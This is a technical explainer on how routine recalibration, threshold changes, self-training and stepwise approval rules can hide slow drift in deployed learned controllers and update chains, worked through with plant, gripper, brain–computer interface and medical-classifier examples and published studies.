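# Detecting slow drift in deployed learned controllers when routine updates mask it

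## What is a learned controller, and what counts as drift?

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that steers a physical or technical process such as a cooling plant, a distillation column or a car. It learns its mapping from measurements to actions by fitting recorded data or by trial and error, instead of following rules written by an engineer. The mapping can keep changing after installation because operators recalibrate and retrain the model to keep it suited to its process. Some of these changes are improvements, but others are slow and unintended, and routine maintenance can remove the signs of an unintended change without correcting it.

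### The feedback loop

Every controller, learned or conventional, works in a feedback loop. A sensor measures some quantity, such as the temperature of the air leaving a cooling coil. The controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and issues an action. An actuator, such as a valve or pump, carries out the action, the process responds, and the sensor measures again. The process, its actuators and its sensors together make up the plant. For nuclear process control, *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and includes human operators among them. An error inside the loop changes the plant and therefore the measurements the controller receives next, whereas a model outside the loop, such as one that advises maintenance staff, can go wrong without moving a valve.

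The plant at step t has a state x(t). The sensors turn it into a measurement o(t) = h(x(t)), the controller computes an action a(t) = π(o(t)), and the plant moves to x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)). The function π is the policy, and controller drift is a slow change in π. An observer of the running plant sees only measurements and actions, and a change in h, f or π can alter both.

In many buildings π is a short formula. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sums the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by an adjustable gain. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of attaching a learner to such a system. The learner can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop and drive the valve itself, share the work with a planner, or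 set the targets and schedules that the PID loops follow. The physical loop is the same in all four, but drift would appear in different places. When the learner drives the valve, its drift appears in the valve positions. When it sets targets, the tracking error can stay small even as the learner drifts, because the PID loops track a bad target as closely as a good one.

### Kinds of learned controller, and how operators update them

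In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, using a reward that scores the result of each action as a number. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) proposes a reinforcement learning agent to regulate the flow of chilled water from four chillers to nine buildings at an Australian university.

An imitation policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes such policies for robots, which map camera images and other sensor data to control targets. Their errors can compound because one misplaced movement can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where another error is more likely.

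The remaining design puts a learned model of the plant inside a planner. The model predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action. The planner searches over sequences of actions, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, carries out its first action and then searches again. This is still a policy because a given state leads to a given action, even though no network outputs the action directly. Retraining the plant model therefore changes the policy even if the planner's code stays the same. Outsiders can have trouble telling which design a company uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control.

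Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning policy has set two valves on a column that purifies butadiene at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the policy trained on a simulator built from plant data, then spent six months making recommendations that operators entered by hand before it took over the valves. *"A world's first" is now routine*, from Yokogawa, which supplied the algorithm, reports that engineers revised the model after studying its behavior and put the new version into operation after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Plant staff were already building another version, and planned to return to the current one if it did not work. An ENEOS manager said at a Yokogawa conference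 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Neither account gives a measurement of how far the policy has moved between versions.

The driver-assistance system openpilot, from the company comma, uses an imitation policy. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes a large network, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, that simulates the road, and a small network that learns to reproduce the driving actions the large one suggests. The large network is a learned plant model, but comma uses it for training, not as a planner in the car. Drivers receive new policies through software releases.

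There is less evidence of routine service in cooling. The *Survey* covers two live tests that Luo and colleagues published in 2022, on a university campus and in a mixed-use building, where a learner set the targets of a trusted controller and saved 9% and 13% of energy compared with the existing heuristic. It classes them as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves that updates more often. It trains every night at 02:00 on the building's own records, in up to 10,000 small steps. An evaluation program scores the new version on data from Sundays left out of training, and the software can then switch to it between two decisions. So far the controller has run only in shadow, meaning it logs the valve positions it would choose while the ordinary building system operates the valves.

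These schedules matter because frequent small updates can change a controller gradually, whereas a network with fixed weights does not drift on its own. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate a machine-learning algorithm to give the same output for the same input, much like other deterministic software. If the weights at Yokkaichi stay fixed between versions, as the accounts suggest, that policy cannot drift between updates unless something around the weights changes, such as the scaling of an input. The same is true of a conventional controller with fixed gains, but not of an adaptive one that retunes itself.

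### Three changes that look alike

If the pumps of a cooling plant run two percentage points faster this August than last, the plant may have changed rather than the controller. A fouled heat exchanger needs more water for the same cooling, and a temperature sensor that reads half a degree high will make a properly working controller increase cooling. Ali and colleagues found that one hotel used 26% more energy per unit of peak enthalpy (the heat content of the outdoor air, including its moisture) in December 2025 than a year earlier. Their valve controller could not have caused the increase because it had never moved a valve.

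The range of inputs may instead have changed while the plant and policy stayed the same. A hot summer or a new tenant brings states that were rare before, and the policy issues different commands in response. For example, at a different hotel in the same study, the one where the valve controller runs in shadow, the fans of the small room units were off in 23% of control cycles, whereas the exported records had shown them always on. The policy can also cause unfamiliar inputs itself, when a mistake puts the plant in a state it rarely reaches.

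Or the policy itself may have changed, so that the same readings now lead to a faster pump.

Each cause calls for a different response. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes this point about robots. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new kind of bottle cap that the robot sees correctly may justify more training. Retraining after every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for wear in the machine. The robot then performs well for a while, but the wear goes unrepaired.

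### Controller drift as a distance

To separate a change in policy from the other two, one can hold the inputs still. Choose N reference states s₁ … s_N from the plant's records and keep them. Let π₀ be the original policy and π_k the policy after k updates. Controller drift is then

D(k) = (1/N) · Σ |π_k(s_i) − π₀(s_i)|

which is the average difference between the two commands over the same states. Weather and wear cannot move D directly, because no live measurement enters it. They can still move it by way of the updates, if the controller trains on data from a hotter or more worn plant.

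If the original policy commands 40, 55 and 70% pump speed in three reference states and the current one commands 41, 55 and 74%, the differences are 1, 0 and 4 percentage points, and their average, D, is about 1.7. The average understates the change in the third state, so it is useful to record the largest difference as well. Ali and colleagues use the median and the 90th percentile of such differences to compare a policy with the building's ordinary control. For the nightly learner, they set a criterion in advance that its median distance from its starting policy should be at most 5 percentage points over four weeks. They had reason to be cautious, because when they replayed sixty days of operation through an earlier specification of the learner, its policy moved 49 to 90 points away from the incumbent.

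The result depends on how D is measured. The hotel controller takes in the last twenty steps as well as the current reading, so a reference state has to include that history. The controller also passes every command through a limiter that allows a change of at most 10 points per step, so comparing commands after the limiter could miss much of a large change in the policy. D can only detect differences at the states chosen for the comparison, and two policies may agree everywhere in mild weather but differ on the hottest days of the year.

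D measures how much a controller's behavior has changed, not whether the change is good. A large value can be what the engineers wanted. Earlier openpilot models did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway, and comma trained the new policy to behave differently there. At Yokkaichi, staff reported valve movements that no human operator would have thought of, so an odd-looking action is weak evidence of a fault. A harmful change can also earn the controller a high reward. Ali and colleagues gave their controller no bonus for using less energy than its target, because such a bonus would reward it for closing a valve while the rooms became uncomfortable. They therefore also measure the share of sizeable departures from the incumbent that go in the physically correct direction. Even if D is zero, an unchanged policy can become wrong for the plant as the plant ages.

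### How drift arrives, and what an update changes

A sudden change is a jump in D at a single update, such as a faulty release. A gradual change is a long run of small increases in D, none of which stands out on its own. Intermittent drift appears only at some times or in some operating states. It can occur even when the weights have changed permanently, if the change affects the commands only when the plant is at high load, for example.

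Updates differ in how much of the controller they change. Recalibration adjusts offsets, scales, thresholds or baselines and leaves most of the model as it was. In openpilot, software in the car corrects the camera image for the angle at which the owner mounted the device, without changing the network. *Physical AI* separates calibration from the weights across a whole fleet. A release specifies the weights, input processing and action scaling, while each robot has its own checked calibration, which may not simply be copied to another robot. Fine-tuning is further training of the deployed model, usually on recent data, as in the hotel's nightly runs. Full retraining produces a new model, sometimes by a new method.

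The size of a change to a controller doesn't reliably predict how much its behaviour will change. For *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, comma replaced the entire training architecture but still aimed for a car that would feel familiar to its drivers. A wrong sensor offset is a single number, but it shifts every command that depends on that sensor.

### A chilled-water plant as an example

In an invented example, a learned controller runs the pumps of a chilled-water plant, and its action is the pump speed as a percentage of full speed. The engineers chose one reference state with fixed values for the outdoor temperature, the water temperatures and the cooling demand. Once a week they feed these values to a copy of the current controller and record the pump speed it commands, which rises by 0.2 percentage points a week.

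The inputs are the same each time, so the rise is controller drift as defined above, with a single reference state. The rise also means that the controller keeps learning in small steps between scheduled services. Staff recalibrate it every four weeks and may record a new baseline for the monitor at the same time. The monitor compares the command in the reference state with its baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by 2 percentage points. The faster pumps may not be a fault, since they might be the right response to a slowly fouling heat exchanger, but they might also just waste electricity.

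## How does recalibration hide a drift?

A monitor can detect drift only by comparing a learned controller's present behaviour with an older record, and routine recalibration often replaces that record. Replacing it masks the drift, weakening or removing its signs while the drift remains. Staff still have good reasons to recalibrate the controller and its monitor, because sensors age, seasons change, and people soon ignore an alarm that goes off every few hours.

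Staff can mask a drift when they reset the monitor's baseline to current behaviour, widen its alarm threshold, correct the controller's output with an offset, or fine-tune the model on logs of its own actions. They may do several of these in one service visit.

### Resetting the baseline

In the chilled-water example, let u(t) be the pump speed that the controller commands in the reference state after t weeks. It starts at u₀ and rises by r points a week:

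u(t) = u₀ + r·t

Staff record a new baseline every T weeks. After the k-th service the baseline is u₀ + r·kT, so until the next service the monitor computes a deviation of

m(t) = u(t) − (u₀ + r·kT) = r·(t − kT)

The starting value u₀ has cancelled out, and so has all the drift that built up before the last service. The deviation is largest just before the next reset, when it reaches rT. If the alarm threshold is h, no alarm ever sounds as long as

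rT < h

Here r is 0.2 points a week, T is four weeks and h is 2 points, so the deviation never exceeds 0.8.

| Week | Drift since week 0 (points) | Deviation from the latest baseline, before any reset (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 52 | 10.4 | 0.8 |

The alarm would sound at week 10 with a fixed baseline, but with the resets it never sounds during the year, even though the pump command in the reference state ends up 10.4 points higher.

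Under this condition, more frequent recalibration makes the monitor weaker. The fastest drift that can stay hidden is h/T, which is 0.5 points a week in this plant, or 26 points a year. If staff reset the baseline every week, the monitor would miss any drift slower than 2 points a week. To catch a drift of 0.2 points a week, staff would have to keep the same baseline for at least ten weeks.

The derivation assumes a constant rate and no noise. The constant rate matters little, since the alarm does not sound as long as the change within each interval is smaller than h, even if the drift is uneven. Noise, however, can trigger an alarm. Suppose the weekly readings are independently and normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the baseline is exact. A reading taken just before a reset then has about a 0.8% chance of crossing the threshold, and the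 chance of an alarm over a year is roughly one in seven. Staff might well dismiss a single alarm as a fluke, particularly if the deviation disappears after the next service.

This reasoning could apply to the monitor that Hariri and Fischer (2026) propose in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*. The monitor is for devices that compute using physical phenomena, such as light or chemical reactions, and they tested it on simulated outputs. Its drift score is the deviation from a reference, such as a calibration baseline, divided by the largest tolerable deviation and capped at 1. When reliability declines persistently, the software requests a recalibration. If that recalibration also recorded a new baseline, the score would return to zero even if the device itself was unchanged. The prototype stops at the request, so the simulations do not test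 what happens after a recalibration.

Engineers have a reason to reset the baseline after an intended improvement to the controller, because the old baseline would raise alarms about behaviour they wanted. But discarding the old baseline at the reset hides earlier drift, because the drift distance D is then measured from the policy at the last service instead of the original policy π₀. The same thing happens when engineers approve each model version by comparing it only with its predecessor. A test that adds up small deviations over time also loses its running total if the reset restarts it.

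### Widening the threshold

Suppose instead that the staff leave the baseline unchanged. The alarm sounds at week 10. They inspect the pumps, find nothing broken, record a false alarm and raise the threshold from 2 points to 4. At week 20 the alarm sounds again and they raise the threshold to 6. By the end of the year they have recorded five false alarms and the threshold is 12 points.

The monitor has also become more sensitive to sudden rises than to sudden falls. The command is already 10.4 points above the baseline, so a further sudden rise of 1.6 points would trigger the alarm, but a sudden fall would have to reach 22.4 points.

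Software can automate this adjustment by collecting scores from a recent period that staff believe was normal and setting the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of those scores exceeds it. If the drift was already present in that period, its effect on the scores is counted as normal noise.

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested this kind of recalibration on data spanning four years. Their system is an anomaly detector, not a controller. It monitors a small but fully working water-treatment plant, built as a testbed for security research, and is meant to detect cyberattacks. The network learns to reconstruct the plant's normal readings, and its score s is the average reconstruction error. The alarm depends on how much the score rises from one ten-second window to the next:

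c(t) = max(0, s(t) − s(t−1))

They set the threshold so that about one normal window in a thousand would exceed it, giving roughly one false alarm every three hours.

A model trained on physical-sensor data from 2015 gave three or four false alarms an hour when applied to normal operation in 2017, repeatedly from the same few sensors. The researchers interpret a rising false-alarm rate as a sign that normal behaviour has moved away from the calibration data. They then recalibrated the threshold with the 2017 data and left the network unchanged. The false-alarm rate stayed stable in the 2019 data, but the model could no longer detect attacks effectively. A model retrained on 2017 data had the same problem.

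Another version of the detector used network traffic and the contents of control messages. Recalibration and retraining each kept the false-alarm rate steady for this version also, but the models caught only 2 of 6 attacks. Their squared prediction errors rose in the data from December 2019.

Masking would produce this pattern, because recalibration restored the alarm rate without restoring the detector's ability to catch attacks. But the attack count is weak evidence. The traffic-based version had caught only 22 of 41 attacks in the 2015 data used to develop it. At that rate, it would catch two or fewer out of six more than a quarter of the time by chance, if the attacks were independent. The total of six is also uncertain, since the paper's dataset overview lists ten attacks for this version in December 2019. Koistinen and colleagues also blame the limited features they extracted from the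 traffic, and they suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed, which a new threshold cannot fix.

The rising prediction errors are better evidence that something was still changing. The alarm score responds weakly to such slow growth because it uses only the increase between neighbouring windows. If the error climbed steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 over a month, each step would add less than a millionth.

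The paper recommends recalibrating frequently and tracking the false-alarm rate as an early indicator of drift. Recalibration is meant to return that rate to its target, so the two recommendations conflict unless staff read the rate before they recalibrate. Staff could also check how far each recalibration moved the threshold.

Drift in a retrained detector can also be deliberate, when an attacker slowly contaminates the data from which the detector learns what is normal.

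### Correcting the output and leaving the cause

Recalibration can adjust the controller as well as its monitor. At the week-4 service, staff might see that the pump command in the reference state is 0.8 points too high and subtract 0.8 from every command. The fixed baseline that would have exposed the drift in the earlier examples would not reveal this drift, because the command in the reference state has returned to its original value. If the cause remains, staff have to subtract another 0.8 at the next service. After a year the total correction is 10.4 points.

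A single offset fully corrects the drift only if the drift is the same in every operating state. Suppose the command rises by 0.2 points a week in the reference state, by 0.5 at peak load and not at all at light load. After 52 weeks, the offset leaves the pumps 15.6 points too fast at peak load and 10.4 points too slow at light load. The monitor computes a deviation of zero because it tests only the reference state.

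Here the correction has made the controller worse at light load, where it had not drifted. Adding up the offsets can still recover the drift in the reference state, if the updates don't erase the record of them.

An offset is the right correction when the cause of the error is also an offset. If a temperature sensor reads half a degree high in all conditions, subtracting half a degree at the input fixes every command that depends on it. Problems arise when staff correct the output instead because it is convenient, without finding out where the error came from.

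### Retraining around a worn machine

Retraining can hide a fault in the plant in much the same way, which is why *Physical AI* warns against retraining after every deviation. Worn pads or a warmer actuator can make the same command produce a different result.

For an invented example, take a robot gripper that holds a 200-gram glass vial between two fingers. Friction has to support the vial's weight of about 2 newtons. If each finger presses with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, the grip holds when

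2μN ≥ 2 newtons

With new pads, μ is 0.8, and each finger must press with 1.25 newtons. The pads then wear until μ is 0.4, and vials begin to slip. Engineers gather examples of the failures, add demonstrations of successful grasps and retrain the policy. The retrained policy presses with 2.5 newtons, and the success rate recovers.

If the glass breaks at 3 newtons, however, the safety margin has shrunk from 1.75 newtons to 0.5. Once μ falls to about 0.33, no force will hold the vial without breaking it, and further training cannot help. Until then, the problem is not visible in the success rate, but it is visible in the control effort because the gripper already needs twice the force to hold the same vial.

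The drift distance D would be large after this retraining because the policy commands a different force in the same reference state. Engineers could easily take the large D as evidence that the retraining had worked, and in a narrow sense it had, since the new policy suits the worn gripper better than the old one did. But they would need to know why the force had to rise before deciding whether to accept the increase.

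*Physical AI* therefore puts diagnosis before training. If a gripper's response changes after it warms up, the monograph recommends checking current, temperature, measured motion and load, then reducing the workload and inspecting the drive or transmission. A revised policy also needs new physical trials on the conditions that caused the failures, on tasks that used to succeed and across the normal range of operation. In the vial example, the policy might pass every trial if only the worn gripper were tested, because it has adapted to that gripper. The monograph also notes that an improved fleet average can hide a regression on one hardware revision.

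These warnings are based on reasoning, and the monograph includes no experiment or field case of masked wear to support them. The detector study by Koistinen and colleagues doesn't provide such a case either, because it replays recorded data from a testbed. The available measurements of long-running systems come from implanted brain–computer interfaces, which are also quite different from a pump controller.

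### Training on the controller's own actions

Operating logs are a convenient source of training data. The software records each state and the action the controller took, and fine-tuning then uses that action as the correct answer for that state. If the action was slightly wrong, the next version learns to repeat the error.

Let e(k) be the deviation of the command from its original value in the reference state after k rounds of fine-tuning, and suppose each round adds a small error b. If training otherwise reproduces the logged actions, then

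e(k+1) = e(k) + b

No term in this equation moves the deviation back towards zero. Testing each version on logs left out of training doesn't reveal the drift, because those logs also contain the drifted actions. A perfect score would only show that the new version matches the previous one.

Now suppose that a share λ of the training examples comes from a trusted source, such as the original demonstrations, in which the command has no deviation. In a simple model where training settles on the weighted average of the examples,

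e(k+1) = (1 − λ)·e(k) + b

and the deviation levels off at b/λ. With b at 0.2 points a week and λ at 10%, it approaches 2 points, whereas without trusted examples it would reach 10.4 points after 52 weekly rounds. This protection lasts only as long as the trusted examples remain right for the plant.

Reinforcement learning is less prone to this loop because a reward depends on what an action achieved, not on whether the controller chose it before. But it gives no such protection for effects the reward leaves out. The hotel valve controller described by Ali and colleagues does not yet close the loop because it has run only in shadow mode.

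Implanted brain–computer interfaces test the loop in real use. Electrodes record neural activity in a paralysed person's brain, and a trained decoder translates it into text or cursor movements. The electrodes move and the neurons change their activity, so a decoder fitted on one day gradually becomes outdated. This is a change in the inputs, not controller drift, but the remedy is frequent retraining, often on the decoder's own output.

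In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) followed one participant for 403 days. In 15 sessions about a month apart, he copied sentences from a screen by attempting to write them by hand. In each session he used a frozen decoder for some sentences and, for others, a version that began as the same model and retrained after every sentence. A language model corrected the decoder's output, and the corrected text served as the training label. Recalibration took about nine seconds per sentence.

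The frozen decoder got 26.51% of words wrong on average, against 6.16% for the retrained one. Recalibration made the participant's sentences far more accurate, but it also hid how much the neural signals had changed. Someone without the frozen decoder's results for comparison would have seen only a fairly steady error rate over more than a year.

The benefit depended on the language model. In a later analysis of the recorded data, Fan and colleagues retrained the decoder on its own uncorrected output, and it got 19.22% of characters wrong, compared with 4.80% when it was retrained on corrected labels. Both figures describe the decoder's output before any correction, so the difference came from what it had learned. When they corrupted letters in otherwise correct labels, the retrained decoder's error rate rose almost in proportion. Training for longer on imperfect labels also eventually made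 it worse. Mixing in earlier data helped, as the equation with λ suggests, and without that data the character error rate was 6.42%.

A language model can correct a label because most decoding errors make a sentence improbable. It is less likely to detect a wrong word that fits the sentence. Pump speeds have no equivalent of grammar, so a plant controller that learned from its own logs would need a different outside check, such as room temperatures, energy readings or an engineer's judgement of sampled actions.

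### A decoder in daily use for nineteen months

The person using an interface can provide that check. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who had lost intelligible speech and the use of his limbs to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. He used a speech decoder at home nearly every day for 19 months, for more than 3,800 hours, and produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of them as completely correct when first decoded and corrected another 12.9% himself. A further 26.1% were mostly correct, and nearly 8% were not.

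The system underwent several kinds of recalibration at once. The software rescaled each input as

z = (x − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation over the preceding 5 to 20 attempts at speech. It also re-estimated the voltage level that counted as a neural spike after each block of recording. Meanwhile the decoder fine-tuned itself in the background on sentences that the participant had confirmed, and the software kept a new version only if it did better on sentences held out from training.

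Rescaling can hide a fading signal. If an electrode picks up less and less activity from nearby neurons, s shrinks too, so z keeps roughly the same spread while a growing share of it is noise. A monitor that received only the rescaled inputs could miss the decline. Card and colleagues provide evidence from before rescaling. More than 90% of the electrodes in each array could reliably detect spiking activity throughout the study. They also compared how strongly speech changed the recorded activity at each electrode on different days. For three of the four arrays, the similarity between days stayed above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, even when the days were more than 18 months apart.

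They also tested the decoder periodically on sentences whose text they already knew. It got more than 99% of words right when the participant vocalised and 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently. Because the correct answers did not come from the decoder's own output, these tests could have revealed a decline that the training loop had masked.

The daily ratings are less independent. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that user confirmation can reduce the need for separate calibration but has to be reliable. The participant reported pressing the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences, but the researchers could not check this. If training keeps only sentences that the decoder got right, the kinds of sentence it is starting to get wrong will also gradually drop out of the data unless the user corrects them.

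Card and colleagues report no results from a frozen decoder over the same period. They also replaced the decoder's architecture on day 600, and the participant switched from vocalised to silent speech during that period. The accuracy record therefore shows that the system as a whole kept working, but not how much stable brain signals and continual updates each contributed, or how far the decoder's own mapping moved.

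*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* avoids this difficulty by using fixed decoders, with which two participants controlled a computer cursor over 142 and 28 days. The researchers computed a measure of instability from the neural activity alone, without knowing where the participants intended to move. It correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 for one participant and 0.72 for the other. They propose using it to decide when to recalibrate. For that purpose, its reference could be reset after each recalibration. To reveal the total change, however, it would have to keep its original reference, or it would be subject to the same condition as the pump monitor, rT < h.

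## How can acceptable updates add up to a large change?

Engineers often approve a new version of a model if it is not much worse than the version it replaces. This is sensible for a single update, because few updates improve everything and a small loss in one respect can be worth a gain in another. But over many updates, these losses can add up and produce a model that nobody would have accepted as a direct replacement for the original.

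Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an accepted one. If each accepted drug then becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. Bio-creep resembles the baseline reset in a monitor, except that the moving reference affects which versions go into service rather than when the alarm sounds.

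### How the losses accumulate

Feng and colleagues simulated classifiers that sort patients into ill and healthy, and scored them on two measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. A version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure m, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one

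where ε is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the rule permits. With a margin of zero, each version has to match or beat the last on every measure, so a chain of acceptable versions can only improve. But a zero margin would also block a version that gains ten points of sensitivity and loses a tenth of a point of specificity. With a positive margin, B can be an acceptable replacement for A, and C for B, while C is not an acceptable replacement for A.

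In their first simulation the margin is 0.05. Each proposed version loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the two measures take turns. Every proposal is therefore acceptable when compared with its predecessor. But after two approved updates both measures have lost 0.025 and gained 0.0125, a net loss of 0.0125 each. After 20 approved updates the loss on each is

10 × 0.025 − 10 × 0.0125 = 0.125

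A classifier that began with a sensitivity of 0.79 would end at about 0.66 without failing a comparison. The margin allows even larger losses. If each update lost almost 0.05 on one measure and gained almost nothing on the other, 20 updates could lower both by nearly 0.5.

A careful and honest manufacturer could still propose such versions. Feng and colleagues mention simpler or cheaper models that use fewer inputs, and models that repeatedly overfit their training data. Plant operators might likewise drop an unreliable sensor from a controller's inputs, or replace the controller's network with a smaller one that runs on cheaper hardware.

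### Which earlier version to compare with

The study compares several rules for approving updates automatically. Reset requires a new version to be acceptable compared with the latest approved version, while Baseline requires it to be acceptable compared with the first. Both rules use a statistical test at the 5% level and put no limit on the errors that accumulate over many tests.

The other two rules do limit them. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. BAC (bad approval count) keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window at or below a set level, which was 0.2 per 15 rounds in the simulations. It tests each new version against all its approved predecessors, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. Each family of tests uses part of an error budget, which recovers when those tests leave the window.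 With an infinite window, the budget would never recover and approvals would eventually stop.

BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) allows more bad approvals if the model has also improved. An approved version becomes a benchmark when it proves better than the previous benchmark, and each new benchmark adds to the error budget. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

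They ran each simulation 50 times, and the table gives the averages. The first simulation uses the deteriorating proposals described above and lasts 200 rounds. The second lasts 100 rounds, and its proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Final specificity was within 0.005 of final sensitivity in every case.

| Approval rule | Compares a new version with | Deteriorating: updates approved | Deteriorating: final sensitivity | Periodic: updates approved | Periodic: final sensitivity |
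|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Reset | latest approved version | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | first version | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| BAC | every approved version | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |
| BABR | every approved version | 0.9 | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.799 |

With deteriorating proposals, the classifier under Reset lost 0.073 of its sensitivity, more than the margin that each update had to respect. Reset approved only about nine updates in 200 rounds because there were often too few data to prove a gain of 0.0125. Each proposal really was acceptable compared with its predecessor, so more data would have led to more approvals, faster bio-creep and a larger loss. More powerful tests therefore don't solve the problem if they compare updates with the wrong version.

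The other rules stopped after about one update because a second update in a row leaves both measures 0.0125 below the original, and the new version is no longer better on either.

Always comparing updates with the original protects against falling below the starting point, but it does not protect improvements made since then. In the periodic simulation, the first classifier had a sensitivity of only 0.697. Once the proposals had improved to around 0.8, a version could lose much of that improvement and still beat the original. Baseline, which uses this rule, approved about 42 updates, and performance swung up and down almost as much as if every proposal had gone into service. Reset did best in this simulation, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR.

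Protection against bad updates also delays good ones. In another simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures. Average sensitivity over the 20 rounds was 0.790 when every update was approved automatically, 0.771 under Reset, 0.753 under BAC, and 0.682 with no updates.

### When conditions change during the tests

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by making performance rise and fall in a sine wave, with proposals that were worse on average than the approved version. BAC still controlled the errors as long as the proposals were worse at every moment. But when the waves were half a period apart, some bad proposals looked better at the time of the test, and the average sensitivity under BAC fell to 0.687, below the 0.712 of a classifier that was never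 updated.

Seasons could have the same effect on a cooling plant. A controller fine-tuned in spring might outperform its predecessor in April and pass its tests, then do worse than its predecessor in August. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on either rule. They also conclude that no automatic rule they studied can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and they suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

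The study leaves out software that prescribes treatment, which regulators judge by patient outcomes. A plant controller is more like that software than like a diagnostic classifier, because the controller's output changes the process it measures.

### Declaring in advance what an update may change

An approval test based on scores can also miss a large change in behaviour. For example, if a new version corrects a hundred old mistakes and makes a hundred new ones, its accuracy stays the same. Feng and colleagues' tests also need the correct answer for each case, which operators often lack.

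Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a check that needs no correct answers. Before training an update, the developer declares the region of inputs where behaviour is supposed to change, called a declared change envelope. Every decision that changes outside this region counts as leakage, even if the new decision is better. For an old model f₀, a new model f₁ and a declared region E, the leakage is

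λ = P(f₀ and f₁ decide differently | the input is outside E)

The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the text. Without the hash, the developer could draw the region around whatever had changed, and the leakage would always be zero. A region that covers all inputs would also give zero leakage, so the developer has to report the region's size.

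Usama and Qadir tested the idea on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the inputs were multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, and the decision was the letter of the chosen answer. One update trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, the region where the developer had declared changes. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the test questions. The model changed its answers to 22.1% of them and to 9.9% of the other questions. Changed answers inside the declared region were therefore about 4.1% of all test questions, compared with 8.1% outside it, so only a third of the changes were in the declared region.

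The other updates made with the same training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, had similar results. In the updates for medicine, law and a new labelling rule, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. Numerical noise explains little of this, since rerunning the unchanged Qwen model with its inputs grouped into different batches changed 0.7% of its decisions.

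In the medical and legal updates, 7 to 13% of the two main models' decisions outside the declared region switched between right and wrong, but net accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. In the Qwen medical update, for example, 7.7% of decisions outside the region switched, about 4.4% from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy there rose by 1.1 points.

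The labelling update did more visible damage. It was meant to teach the models to file science and technology news under business, and it worked for about 83% of those articles. But accuracy outside news classification fell by 7 to 11 points. In the training questions, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" option D. The models had partly learned a rule about letters, and most of the changed answers to unrelated questions moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%.

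Usama and Qadir then trained the model with a penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on a sample of ordinary questions. This technique, which they call anchoring, reduced leakage from Qwen's labelling update to 1.6% and kept the intended change. For the medical update, leakage fell from 9.9% to 3.3%, but in a larger test the model lost part of its small gain on medical questions. The usual remedies, such as training less or mixing in old examples, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

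### Testing while the data come in

To measure leakage, an operator runs the old and new models on the same inputs and counts disagreements outside the declared region. If the operator repeats an ordinary statistical test as the count grows and stops once the result seems clear, each look is another chance for a lucky run to pass an update that should fail. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, an operator who recalculated a standard confidence limit after every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the 2% tolerance, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

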